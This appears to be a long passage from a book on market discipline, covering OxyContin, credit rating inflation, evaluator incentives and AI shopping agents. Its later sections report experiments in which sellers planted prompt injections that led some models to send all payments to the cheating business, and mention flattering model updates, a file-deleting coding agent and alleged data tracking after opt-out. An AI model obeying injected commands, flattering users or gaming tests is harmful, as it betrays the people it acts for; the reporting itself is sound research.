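Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in 1996. Each tablet held a large dose of the opioid oxycodone because it released the drug slowly over 12 hours. Crushing the tablet could release most of that dose at once, and according to *Pain Therapy Guided by Purpose and Perspective*, this was already known at launch. The label told patients not to crush the tablets, but it also said that slow absorption was believed to make abuse less likely, and Purdue built its marketing on that claim.

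Sales of Purdue's opioid painkiller OxyContin grew from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000. The first press reports of abuse appeared that year, according to GAO's *Prescription Drugs* (2003), a report by US congressional investigators. Prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. In 2007, Purdue paid more than $600 million over misleading marketing, but sales reached $3.1 billion in 2010.

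A doctor chooses a prescription opioid, an insurer often pays for it, and the patient bears the risk of addiction. *Pills and the damage done* describes a campaign, begun in 1996, to have doctors check pain as a "fifth vital sign". The health service for American veterans adopted the practice and asked patients how satisfied they were with their pain treatment. Satisfaction can rise on the day of treatment, while addiction takes longer to appear, so this proxy favored strong opioids.

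Insurers had a reason to prefer cheap drugs. ProPublica and *The New York Times* found in 2017 that only about a third of people in Medicare drug plans had any coverage for Butrans, a painkiller with a lower risk of dependence. Almost all the plans covered common opioids, usually without requiring prior approval.

Pain treatment and the economy both changed in the 1990s, so the rise in overdoses doesn't by itself show that OxyContin was the cause. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021) separated the drug's effect using a difference in state prescribing rules. When OxyContin was launched, five states required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Doctors disliked the extra work and the scrutiny. Purdue concluded from its own market research that it should promote OxyContin only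 in states without these forms.

By 2000, the other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the triplicate states. Before the launch, the triplicate states had higher rates of overdose deaths, but the trends were similar in both groups. Within a few years, the other states had the higher rates. The researchers estimate that if those states had required the forms in 1996, they would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths and 45 percent fewer opioid overdose deaths from 1996 to 2017.

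The difference could have come from the forms or from the marketing that Purdue withheld. All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, yet their death rates continued to grow more slowly. Indiana and Michigan had dropped theirs in 1994, and their deaths rose much as they did in states that had never had them. Both facts suggest that marketing caused the difference. The study has only five triplicate states and no state-by-state record of Purdue's early spending, so Alpert and colleagues inferred the spending pattern from internal documents and later payments to doctors. But hydrocodone, an opioid that the forms mostly didn't cover, was about equally common in both groups of states, which makes a general difference in attitudes to opioids a less likely explanation.

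The opioid case undermines the fifth condition, that lost business reaches the people in charge. Patients who became dependent needed more prescriptions, so the harm raised sales. Purdue sent its sales representatives to the doctors who prescribed the most opioids, who would have included many whose patients were in most danger.

### The crush-resistant tablet

Purdue eventually sold a tablet that was harder to crush, partly because of competition. *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) traces the decision through the company's internal documents. In January 2004, a court ruled that Purdue couldn't enforce its patents against a rival that wanted to sell a generic version. Purdue's consultants at McKinsey then recommended work on "abuse-resistant" tablets, which could have patents of their own.

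In a 2005 email, a McKinsey consultant doubted that the new tablet would protect Purdue's sales unless regulators required every company to make one. Purdue won its appeal in 2006 and slowed work on the tablet. It reached the market in August 2010, after tighter regulation had made it more valuable. DiMario and colleagues conclude that Purdue was protecting its profits rather than its patients. But McKinsey had projected a 2009 launch from the start, so the slowdown may have delayed the tablet by only about a year.

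By 2010, many people were already dependent on opioids. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. There was less evidence that overall opioid deaths had fallen in these states, probably because people switched to other drugs. Opioid prescriptions per person peaked in 2012, but opioid deaths continued to rise until 2022, by then mostly because of illegally made fentanyl.

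The sixth condition is that the problem is fixed before the damage becomes irreversible. A crush-resistant opioid tablet in 1996 might have prevented some people from becoming dependent. When one was introduced in 2010, it also pushed people who were already dependent toward a more dangerous supply.

### Hazards that markets corrected faster

Three cases can't show how often markets fail, and a defender of markets can fairly object that people remember these ones because the correction took so long. A list of quick corrections would be biased too, because it would leave out faults nobody has found yet. To measure the rate of failure, someone would have to list hazards before knowing how any of them turned out.

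Some corrections have been quick. Samsung released its Galaxy Note 7 phone on August 19, 2016, and owners soon reported that the batteries were catching fire. On September 2, almost two weeks before the formal American recall, the company offered to replace 2.5 million phones. Some replacements also caught fire, and Samsung ended production on October 11, less than eight weeks after the release.

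All six conditions held. The harm fell mainly on the phone's owner, who could easily tell what had caused it. Other phones were on sale and easy to switch to, and Samsung's managers saw the lost sales at once. The first repair didn't work, but customers discovered that within weeks too.

Customers have even acted on harm to others. In 1988, an activist's film showed dolphins dying in tuna nets, and a boycott followed. In April 1990, StarKist promised to sell only tuna caught without harming dolphins, and its two main American rivals made the same promise that day. The film had shown people the harm, and other tuna was cheap. But fishing crews had been killing dolphins this way for about 30 years, and buyers still depended on observers aboard the boats to know whether the companies kept their promise.

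Leaded petrol leaves less room for other explanations than a comparison of phones with cigarettes, because the same chemical from the same companies harmed two groups. Refinery workers fell ill within days or weeks, and some died. After 1924 the makers redesigned their plants, and such deaths became much rarer. Children who breathed exhaust fumes lost a few IQ points over several years, but help took half a century to come. The harm to them was slower and harder to trace, and they had no dealings with the makers.

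This pattern fits the earlier calculation of how delay makes cheating profitable, and it gives a rough way to sort AI faults. A coding agent that deletes files is like the burning phone, while the flattering adviser is more like the exhaust fumes.

### Updates, spread and usage data

AI companies can repair a product much faster than any of these industries could. Purdue had to develop a new tablet and get it approved, and drivers with older cars needed time to replace them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and users didn't have to return anything. AI products also don't depend on an ingredient like nicotine or lead, although a company whose revenue depends on flattery might be in a similar position.

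AI faults can also spread faster. OxyContin prescriptions took five years to grow from about 317,000 a year to 7.2 million. The GPT-4o update reached its users in two days, and ChatGPT now has more than a billion users. If a fault in an AI product takes ten years to become apparent, a large part of the world's population could have used the product by then.

Frequent updates also make slow harms harder to study. Doll and Hill could ask patients about decades of smoking because cigarettes had changed fairly little. An AI model may be gone after a year, so researchers who find a problem in long-term users will struggle to tell which version caused it. They may also have no one to compare those users with. Alpert and colleagues could compare states only because Purdue had promoted OxyContin unevenly, whereas AI companies often release a model nearly everywhere at once.

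AI companies could get around this problem by following the groups in the A/B tests they already run for years instead of days. They can also search millions of conversations for signs of harm, which no cigarette maker could have done.

But having the data isn't enough. Purdue had detailed records of what individual doctors prescribed, and from the beginning it used them to decide which doctors to visit. According to GAO, Purdue didn't start using them to look for signs of abuse until October 2002, more than two years after the first reports of it.

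## Why did markets reward credit rating agencies for inflated ratings?

Buyers who can't judge a product can rely on someone else to grade it, as diners in Los Angeles relied on hygiene inspectors. Credit rating agencies grade debts for investors. But the borrowers pay the agencies, and before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that wanted a better grade could often take its business to another agency.

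### What a rating is and who pays for it

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P and Fitch use a scale from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a debt already in default. Anything from BBB upward counts as "investment grade". Moody's, the other large agency, uses a similar scale.

Investors used to pay for ratings. In the early 1970s the agencies began to charge issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds, because cheap photocopying let investors share ratings with each other. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) reports that by 2008 S&P was charging corporate issuers up to 0.0425 percent of the amount borrowed, or $425,000 on $1 billion. Issuers want a high rating because it lowers the interest they pay. Investors mostly want an accurate rating, but they don't pay the agency for it,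 just as users of free chatbots don't pay the companies that run them.

Regulators also created demand for ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using the ratings of S&P, Moody's and Fitch in its rules on how much capital financial firms must hold, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Other rules stopped some insurers and pension funds from buying anything rated below investment grade.

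### How risky mortgages became AAA securities

Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages of equal size, each with a 10 percent chance of default, and that borrowers who default repay nothing. The bank sells the pool in two layers. The lower layer absorbs the losses from the first 20 defaults, so the upper layer, which is 80 percent of the pool, loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

If borrowers default independently of one another, the chance of more than 20 defaults is about 1 in 1,200. An agency might then rate the upper layer AAA, letting the bank turn four-fifths of a pool of risky loans into a top-rated security.

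Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a housing slump. In a slump 37 percent of borrowers default on average, and otherwise 7 percent do. Each mortgage still has a 10 percent chance of default (0.1 × 37 + 0.9 × 7 = 10). But nearly every slump produces more than 20 defaults, so the upper layer now loses money about one time in ten. So the upper layer's rating depends on how strongly the agency expects defaults to happen together, which is called their correlation.

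Banks repeated the process with the lower layers, which were hard to sell. They bought these layers from many pools, combined them, and cut them into new layers, creating one kind of collateralized debt obligation (CDO). An agency that expected the pools to fail independently could also rate most of the CDO AAA, although a single national slump could hit every pool.

### Designing a security to get its rating

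*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a CDO got its rating. The offering documents typically made certain ratings a condition of the sale. The bank arranging the deal could run the agency's rating software for free before asking for a rating, and could resize the layers if the result was too low. If the bank and the agency still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

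Ratings were a proxy for safety, and banks designed securities to meet the rating criteria. Many deals only just qualified for their ratings, like the restaurants that scored exactly 90. Customers could easily switch agencies, and an agency noticed at once when it lost a deal, so two of the six conditions for market discipline held unusually well. But the customers who could switch were the banks, which wanted higher ratings.

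Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, growth of about 17 percent a year. According to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*, issuers paid the agencies nearly $5 billion in 2006.

Then house prices fell. In the first two weeks of July 2007, the agencies gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. On July 10, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's and S&P eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on mortgage securities and CDOs to below investment grade.

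The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those from 2006. The commission blamed poor models, pressure from the banks that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and weak public oversight. It called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", as HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reports.

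### Ratings compared with the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang obtained data that one of the three large agencies used to rate 916 CDOs between 1997 and 2007. They could compare the share of each CDO that the agency's model classed as AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA.

The actual AAA share was larger than the model allowed in 84 percent of cases, and larger by 12.1 percentage points on average. The agency added the most to the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed 42.6 percent of the CDO to be AAA and the agency allowed 69.4 percent. In the top fifth, where the model allowed 85.3 percent, the agency added almost nothing.

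Neither the experience of a CDO's managers nor its insurance and other protections explained these additions, although analysts sometimes have good reasons to depart from a model. CDOs with larger additions also had more downgrades later. If the analysts had known something the model left out, those CDOs should have done no worse than the rest.

The agency also departed from its published standard for how rarely an AAA security should default. Only 1.4 percent of the AAA layers sold before April 2007 met it, and more than 90 percent met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had made neither departure, the AAA layers would have averaged a BBB rating and been worth about $86 billion less.

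### How choice among agencies can inflate ratings

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose a security's correct rating is 80 points, and each agency's estimate is equally likely to be 70 or 90. With one agency, the average rating is 80. An issuer that can get two ratings and publish only the higher one will publish a 90 three times out of four, which raises the average published rating to 85. With three agencies, the average is 87.5.

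The bias is smaller for simple securities, because agencies disagree less about them. If each estimate were equally likely to be 78 or 82, the higher of two would average 81, only one point above the average estimate. Mortgage CDOs were very complex. Investors could undo the bias by assuming that the issuer had hidden the worse ratings, so the model applies only if investors take ratings at face value. AI developers who publish the best of many leaderboard scores benefit from the same bias.

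In a model by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, agencies may inflate ratings deliberately. An agency that gives a bad security a good rating earns a fee, but risks its reputation if the security fails. In a simplified example, the fee is $1 million and investors have a 10 percent chance of finding out. A lone agency with $16 million of future profits at stake expects to lose $1.6 million by inflating the rating, so it stays honest. If a competitor takes half of those profits, the expected loss falls to $800,000, which is less than the fee, so the agency gains by inflating the rating.

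A boom has a similar effect. If fewer securities fail and the chance of discovery drops to 5 percent, even the lone agency expects to lose only $800,000. Inflating ratings is also more profitable when more investors trust them without checking.

If issuers were only hiding bad ratings, a security that both Moody's and S&P had rated AAA should have been safer than one with a single AAA rating. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA layers of CDOs were more likely to default if they had both ratings. The two agencies often made different assumptions about correlation, yet the AAA layers they approved were typically the same size. This suggests that each agency adjusted its result to match the other's.

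Issuers probably did some shopping too. *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010) found that later downgrades were more common among layers that only S&P had rated.

### What happened when Fitch grew

Becker and Milbourn studied competition among agencies that rate corporate bonds, a market Moody's and S&P had dominated for decades. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew more in some industries than in others, which let them compare industries. In real estate, Fitch's share averaged 17 percent before 2001 and 42 percent afterwards, while in air, sea and road transport it rose only from 12 to 15 percent.

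Where Fitch gained more market share, ratings from the older agencies rose. When Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, or one in nine after the researchers adjusted for changes in each firm's finances. Ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

Ratings also became worse at predicting default. By one estimate, where Fitch's market share was low, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

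Issuers shopping for the highest rating can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which fits Klein and Leffler's theory.

This result is disputed because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have changed anyway. Becker and Milbourn tested several versions of this objection and rejected them, but *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings. For government debt, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller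 agency, DBRS, did. None of these studies covers mortgage securities, where Fitch was already large.

### Error, regulation and willing investors

S&P has said it regrets that, "like many others", it did not foresee how fast and how far the housing market would fall. Banks' losses make this claim more believable. By October 2008, Citigroup had written off $34.1 billion on CDOs of this kind and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. Both had arranged many CDOs themselves, and they are unlikely to have kept so many if everyone there had known the ratings were wrong.

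Honest error can explain a bad model, but not why an agency departed from its own model mainly where the results were unfavorable. Incentives can also let an honest error persist, because an agency that earns more from an optimistic assumption has little reason to pay people to question it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the agencies had put too few resources into rating and monitoring securities.

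Defenders of markets can fairly put part of the blame on regulation. An insurer that may buy only investment-grade bonds needs a bond to have that rating, whether or not the rating is accurate. The subcommittee agreed that such rules put pressure on agencies to inflate ratings. But the rules also applied to corporate bonds, whose ratings held up far better, so regulation can't be the whole explanation.

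Many investors also liked high ratings. A fund manager limited to AAA securities could earn slightly more interest from a mortgage CDO than from a government bond, and a downgrade would have forced a sale. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes Moody's chief executive telling his board in October 2007 that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends".

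### The agencies after the crisis

S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the federal government and states, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Neither lost its place in the market. According to the SEC (2025), S&P had issued 50 percent of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2023, Moody's 32 percent and Fitch 12 percent. The three agencies' combined share had fallen only from 98.8 percent in 2007 to 94.2 percent. Moody's had record revenue of $7.1 billion in 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report*.

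Smaller agencies have done better in asset-backed securities, which include mortgage pools. The big three now have 67 percent of ratings in that category. Since competition may have contributed to inflated ratings, the smaller agencies' success there isn't clearly an improvement.

In 2010, Congress told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but the same law left issuers paying for ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. State insurance regulators still use ratings to decide how much capital insurers need. Some of these ratings are private, so only the issuer and a few others can see them, as the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) explains. A list of press reports compiled by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, includes an October 2025 warning that ratings of private loans may be "systemically"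 inflated.

### Who should pay AI evaluators?

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could face similar pressure. If a developer chooses and pays its own evaluators, it can replace a strict one the next year. It can also train its models on tests it has seen, much as banks used the rating software. If insurers or governments start requiring a passing result, developers will want to pass whether or not the result is accurate.

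An SEC rule limits how much an agency can depend on any one client by barring it from issuing or maintaining a rating for a client that provided 10 percent or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones, a small agency, from this rule, according to the agency itself (Egan-Jones, 2026).

This rule would be hard to apply to AI. An evaluator with five clients that pay equal amounts gets 20 percent of its revenue from each, and it would need at least 11 such clients to stay below the limit. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so most of an evaluator's revenue would have to come from others, such as governments or the businesses that buy AI. Egan-Jones gets most of its revenue from investors and argues that this makes its ratings more independent. But a buyer who needs a good rating to satisfy a regulator may also want it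 inflated.

Competition among evaluators doesn't always lower quality. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, among whom competition had good effects. Investors indirectly pay those analysts, whose short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas many corporate bonds get their first rating 10 or 20 years before they mature. Reputation should therefore do more to keep evaluators accurate about coding agents than about the flattering adviser.

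An honest report is also more useful to AI developers than to bond issuers, because a fault in an AI agent can damage the developer's own systems, as the Hugging Face breach did. A developer might therefore want strict private tests but a lenient published grade.

Someone other than the company being evaluated could choose the evaluator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors from a common fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories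 cut their pollution.

The second team could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again. Evaluators could also repeat a test of whether an AI agent breaks into other systems, but they have no equally simple way to check a report on how years of an AI's flattering advice have affected its users.

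## Would AI agents that shop for people restore consumer discipline?

Many shoppers miss hidden fees and put off changing supplier because checking takes time. An AI agent that searches, compares and buys for a person could do this work for almost nothing. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect such agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and making contracts. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) think agents that research products and check prices on their own would bring real markets closer to the ideal market of the first welfare theorem.

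### What a perfect agent would change

A perfect agent would strengthen four of the six conditions. It could read every contract, check each bill and remember past overcharges, so its owner would learn of more harms and their causes. It could also find suppliers the owner had never heard of, and make switching easier by filling in the forms and moving the records. A supplier that treated customers badly would then lose them within days, and its managers would notice.

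A shopping agent wouldn't reduce harm to people outside the purchase. The shop that emails 100,000 strangers would tell its agent to find the best software for sending those emails. An agent also can't make a supplier remove a fault that the agent doesn't check for.

Agents could also make hidden charges less profitable by helping customers notice them, but they could help sustain the practice by making the charges cheaper to avoid. In the earlier hotel example, informed guests prefer the honest hotel once only one guest in ten overlooks the parking charge, and agents could reduce the share that far. But if an agent also finds cheap parking nearby, so that avoiding the charge costs $1 instead of $4, an informed guest stays with the hotel that hides the charge, because she pays $99 in total there and $100 at the honest one. The one guest in ten without an agent pays $118 there.

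### Do agents compare offers?

For *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market in which AI models acted for both buyers and sellers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the lowest price that met the customer's requirements, such as a Mexican restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating. A meal that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its dishes, and one that missed any was worth nothing.

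When given the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers by asking the restaurants about details such as prices and parking. Agents that had to run their own searches did worse, but most of the commercial models still beat a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores the other requirements.

When the number of restaurants in the search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the restaurants listed. Gemini contacted all of them, but its purchases were no better.

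The agents also tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third. If real agents did this, a restaurant would gain more by replying one second faster than by improving its food. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain the trouble with long lists, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first.

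Comparing more options also helps only if the agent knows what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners for the people they represent. If enough traits matter, small errors in the clones lead to worse matches than each person would get by meeting just two candidates.

These results don't rule out better agents. Developers have released much more capable models since, and a programmer could make an agent wait for five offers before choosing. Agents in the simulated market also had no chance to learn from earlier purchases, so the simulation didn't test whether they would remember and avoid a bad supplier.

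### What influences an agent's choice

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed AI agents a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels in each version to measure how much each change affected the agents' choices.

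The table shows what happens to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

Position also strongly affected the agents' choices. All three models favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned toward the first column, Claude toward the middle two and Gemini toward the last two. Claude was about five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced this bias, and it remained when they read a plain list instead of a web page.

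The agents also made simpler mistakes. When eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9 percent of the time. Newer models generally made fewer such errors. People also favor top results and recommended products, but Allouah and colleagues didn't run the same test on people, so we can't tell from the study whether a shopper would do better without an agent.

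The weight the agents gave to ratings is a more serious problem for market discipline, because a rating is a proxy for quality. Ratings are a decent proxy for toothpaste, but users tend to rate flattering answers highly, so an agent that relies on ratings to choose an AI adviser could well choose a flattering one. It would find that adviser faster than its owner could, and would also transfer the owner's records to it.

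### When sellers write for the agent

Sellers can adjust their listings to suit the agents. Allouah and colleagues asked an AI model to rewrite the description of one product in each category to appeal more to a shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when the agent was Claude, 5.6 when it was GPT-4.1 and 4.8 when it was Gemini. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but a few had a very large one. A phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini, although the cover and its price hadn't changed.

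Bansal and colleagues had some businesses in their market use dishonest methods. Some claimed fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at other restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding commands to the AI in ordinary text, such as an order to always choose their restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these methods. GPT-4o and two smaller models that anyone can download were much easier to fool, and prompt injection often made them send all their payments to the cheating business.

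Stronger models should therefore protect shoppers from crude tricks. But a seller can test thousands of descriptions on a copy of the agent before publishing one, which it couldn't do with a human customer. Banks did something similar when they ran the rating agencies' software before asking for a rating.

### Many buyers with the same agent

People make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out. Suppose a desk lamp is worth $30 to every shopper. If half of them overrate it by $5 and half underrate it by $5, their average estimate is right. But if they all use one AI model that overrates the lamp by $5, the lamp's maker can charge $35, and the maker of a better lamp that the model underrates may go out of business.

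According to Hadfield and Koh, agents' mistakes needn't distort prices if each buyer is small compared with the market and the mistakes are independent and average zero. A model that favors one marketplace, or that a seller has learned to manipulate, violates these conditions. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, the agents never chose certain brands of stapler. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash made it favor the top row instead of the bottom, which moved sales between products that hadn't changed. If the developer of a shared model discovers a fault, a fix can spread just as quickly.

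A shared bias can sometimes help buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the gap between what people want and what their agents choose lowers prices, sometimes by enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. For example, a seller might cut its price if agents often rejected offers their owners would have accepted.

Sellers will have agents too. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets, without an agreement between the firms. Shoppers' agents could also overwhelm businesses with requests for quotes. If 100 customers' agents each asked 300 businesses for a quote, the businesses would receive 30,000 requests for 100 sales. Shahidi and colleagues list such congestion among the new problems agents could create, along with deliberately confusing prices.

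### Whose side is the agent on?

Someone whose agent finds a good deal can't tell whether it was the best one. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that the user doesn't know how the company designed the agent or whether it has a reason to promote sponsored products.

Suppose a family pays $600 a year for home insurance. An agent finds two equally good policies, one for $500 and one for $520, and the insurer selling the $520 policy pays the agent's maker a $30 commission. If the agent picks that policy, the maker earns $30 and the family pays $20 more than it needed to. The family sees that it has saved $80 and recommends the agent to friends.

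A maker that charged a subscription and refused commissions would have less reason to do this. But its agent might still choose the insurer whose website is easiest for it to use, and the family still couldn't tell.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

A shopping agent can't compare shops that block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Amazon said Comet secretly accessed customers' accounts and created security risks. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to block agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

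In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The appeals court overturned the order in August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that Comet works through the customer's own browser, so under the federal law against hacking, the customer, not Perplexity, is visiting Amazon's site. The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). But it limited its decision to the facts before it, and shops can still use contracts and technical barriers to restrict agents.

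Amazon soon used both. In September it blocked Muse, a new agent from Meta, and told customers that unauthorized agents break the conditions they had accepted. It also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on December 1 a judge dismissed part of that complaint but let Amazon's claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads go ahead.

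Amazon has some fair objections. It says that Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details, though Meta says the agent can't see passwords. A prompt injection attack on an agent logged in to someone's account could do serious damage. Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

Amazon also has advertising revenue at stake, because in Allouah and colleagues' experiment a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product. If shops admit only their own agents, or those that agree to their terms, customers will have agents to help them within each shop but none that can recommend buying elsewhere.

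### Who judges the agent?

A person who can't judge insurance policies and lets an agent choose one has to judge the agent instead. The agent is partly a credence good, because its owner never sees most of the offers it rejected. A second agent could check the first, but someone would have to check the second. If both run on the same model, they may also make the same mistake.

Some faults don't affect the purchases. A lawsuit filed in November 2026 alleges that Comet kept sending Perplexity the addresses of pages that users visited after they had switched off the relevant setting. The court hasn't ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits Even After They Disabled*. If they are true, a customer could have been satisfied with everything Comet bought without knowing that it was still sending this data.

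People who trust markets have a good answer to the regress. An agent can be easier to judge than the things it buys, because a tester can try it on thousands of past purchases whose results are known. A household would learn much less from its own experience. Suppose one agent makes the best choice 95 percent of the time and another 85 percent. Over ten purchases, the better agent has a 40 percent chance of at least one mistake, and the worse one a 20 percent chance of none. Over 1,000 purchases, the difference would be obvious.

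How well this works depends on the purchase:

| Purchase | What a tester can compare | When the result is known |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | Every fare on sale for that trip | At once |
| Electricity contract | The year's cost under each contract, from meter readings | After a year |
| Machine parts | Defects and late deliveries from each supplier used | Weeks or months |
| Home insurance | Prices at once, but treatment of claims only for those who claim | Often years |
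| AI adviser on politics | No agreed measure | Perhaps never |

Someone testing a shopping agent on flights or electricity can work out what every alternative would have cost. A factory that buys machine parts knows only how its own suppliers performed, so it can test an agent better if it splits its orders between several suppliers than if it always uses the same one. Nobody has a list of past choices between AI advisers that shows which choices were right.

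Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent evaluators publish each agent's biases, such as how strongly it responds to position, price and labels. Testers could also look for hidden commissions by checking whether an agent favors sellers that pay its maker over equally good ones that don't. They would have to repeat the tests after every update and use purchases the developer hasn't seen.

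A business could also have its purchasing staff handle a randomly chosen tenth of its orders and compare their results with the agent's. This would preserve the skills that the industry lost in the earlier example of automated purchasing. But a rival that relied entirely on its agent would save the staff's wages.
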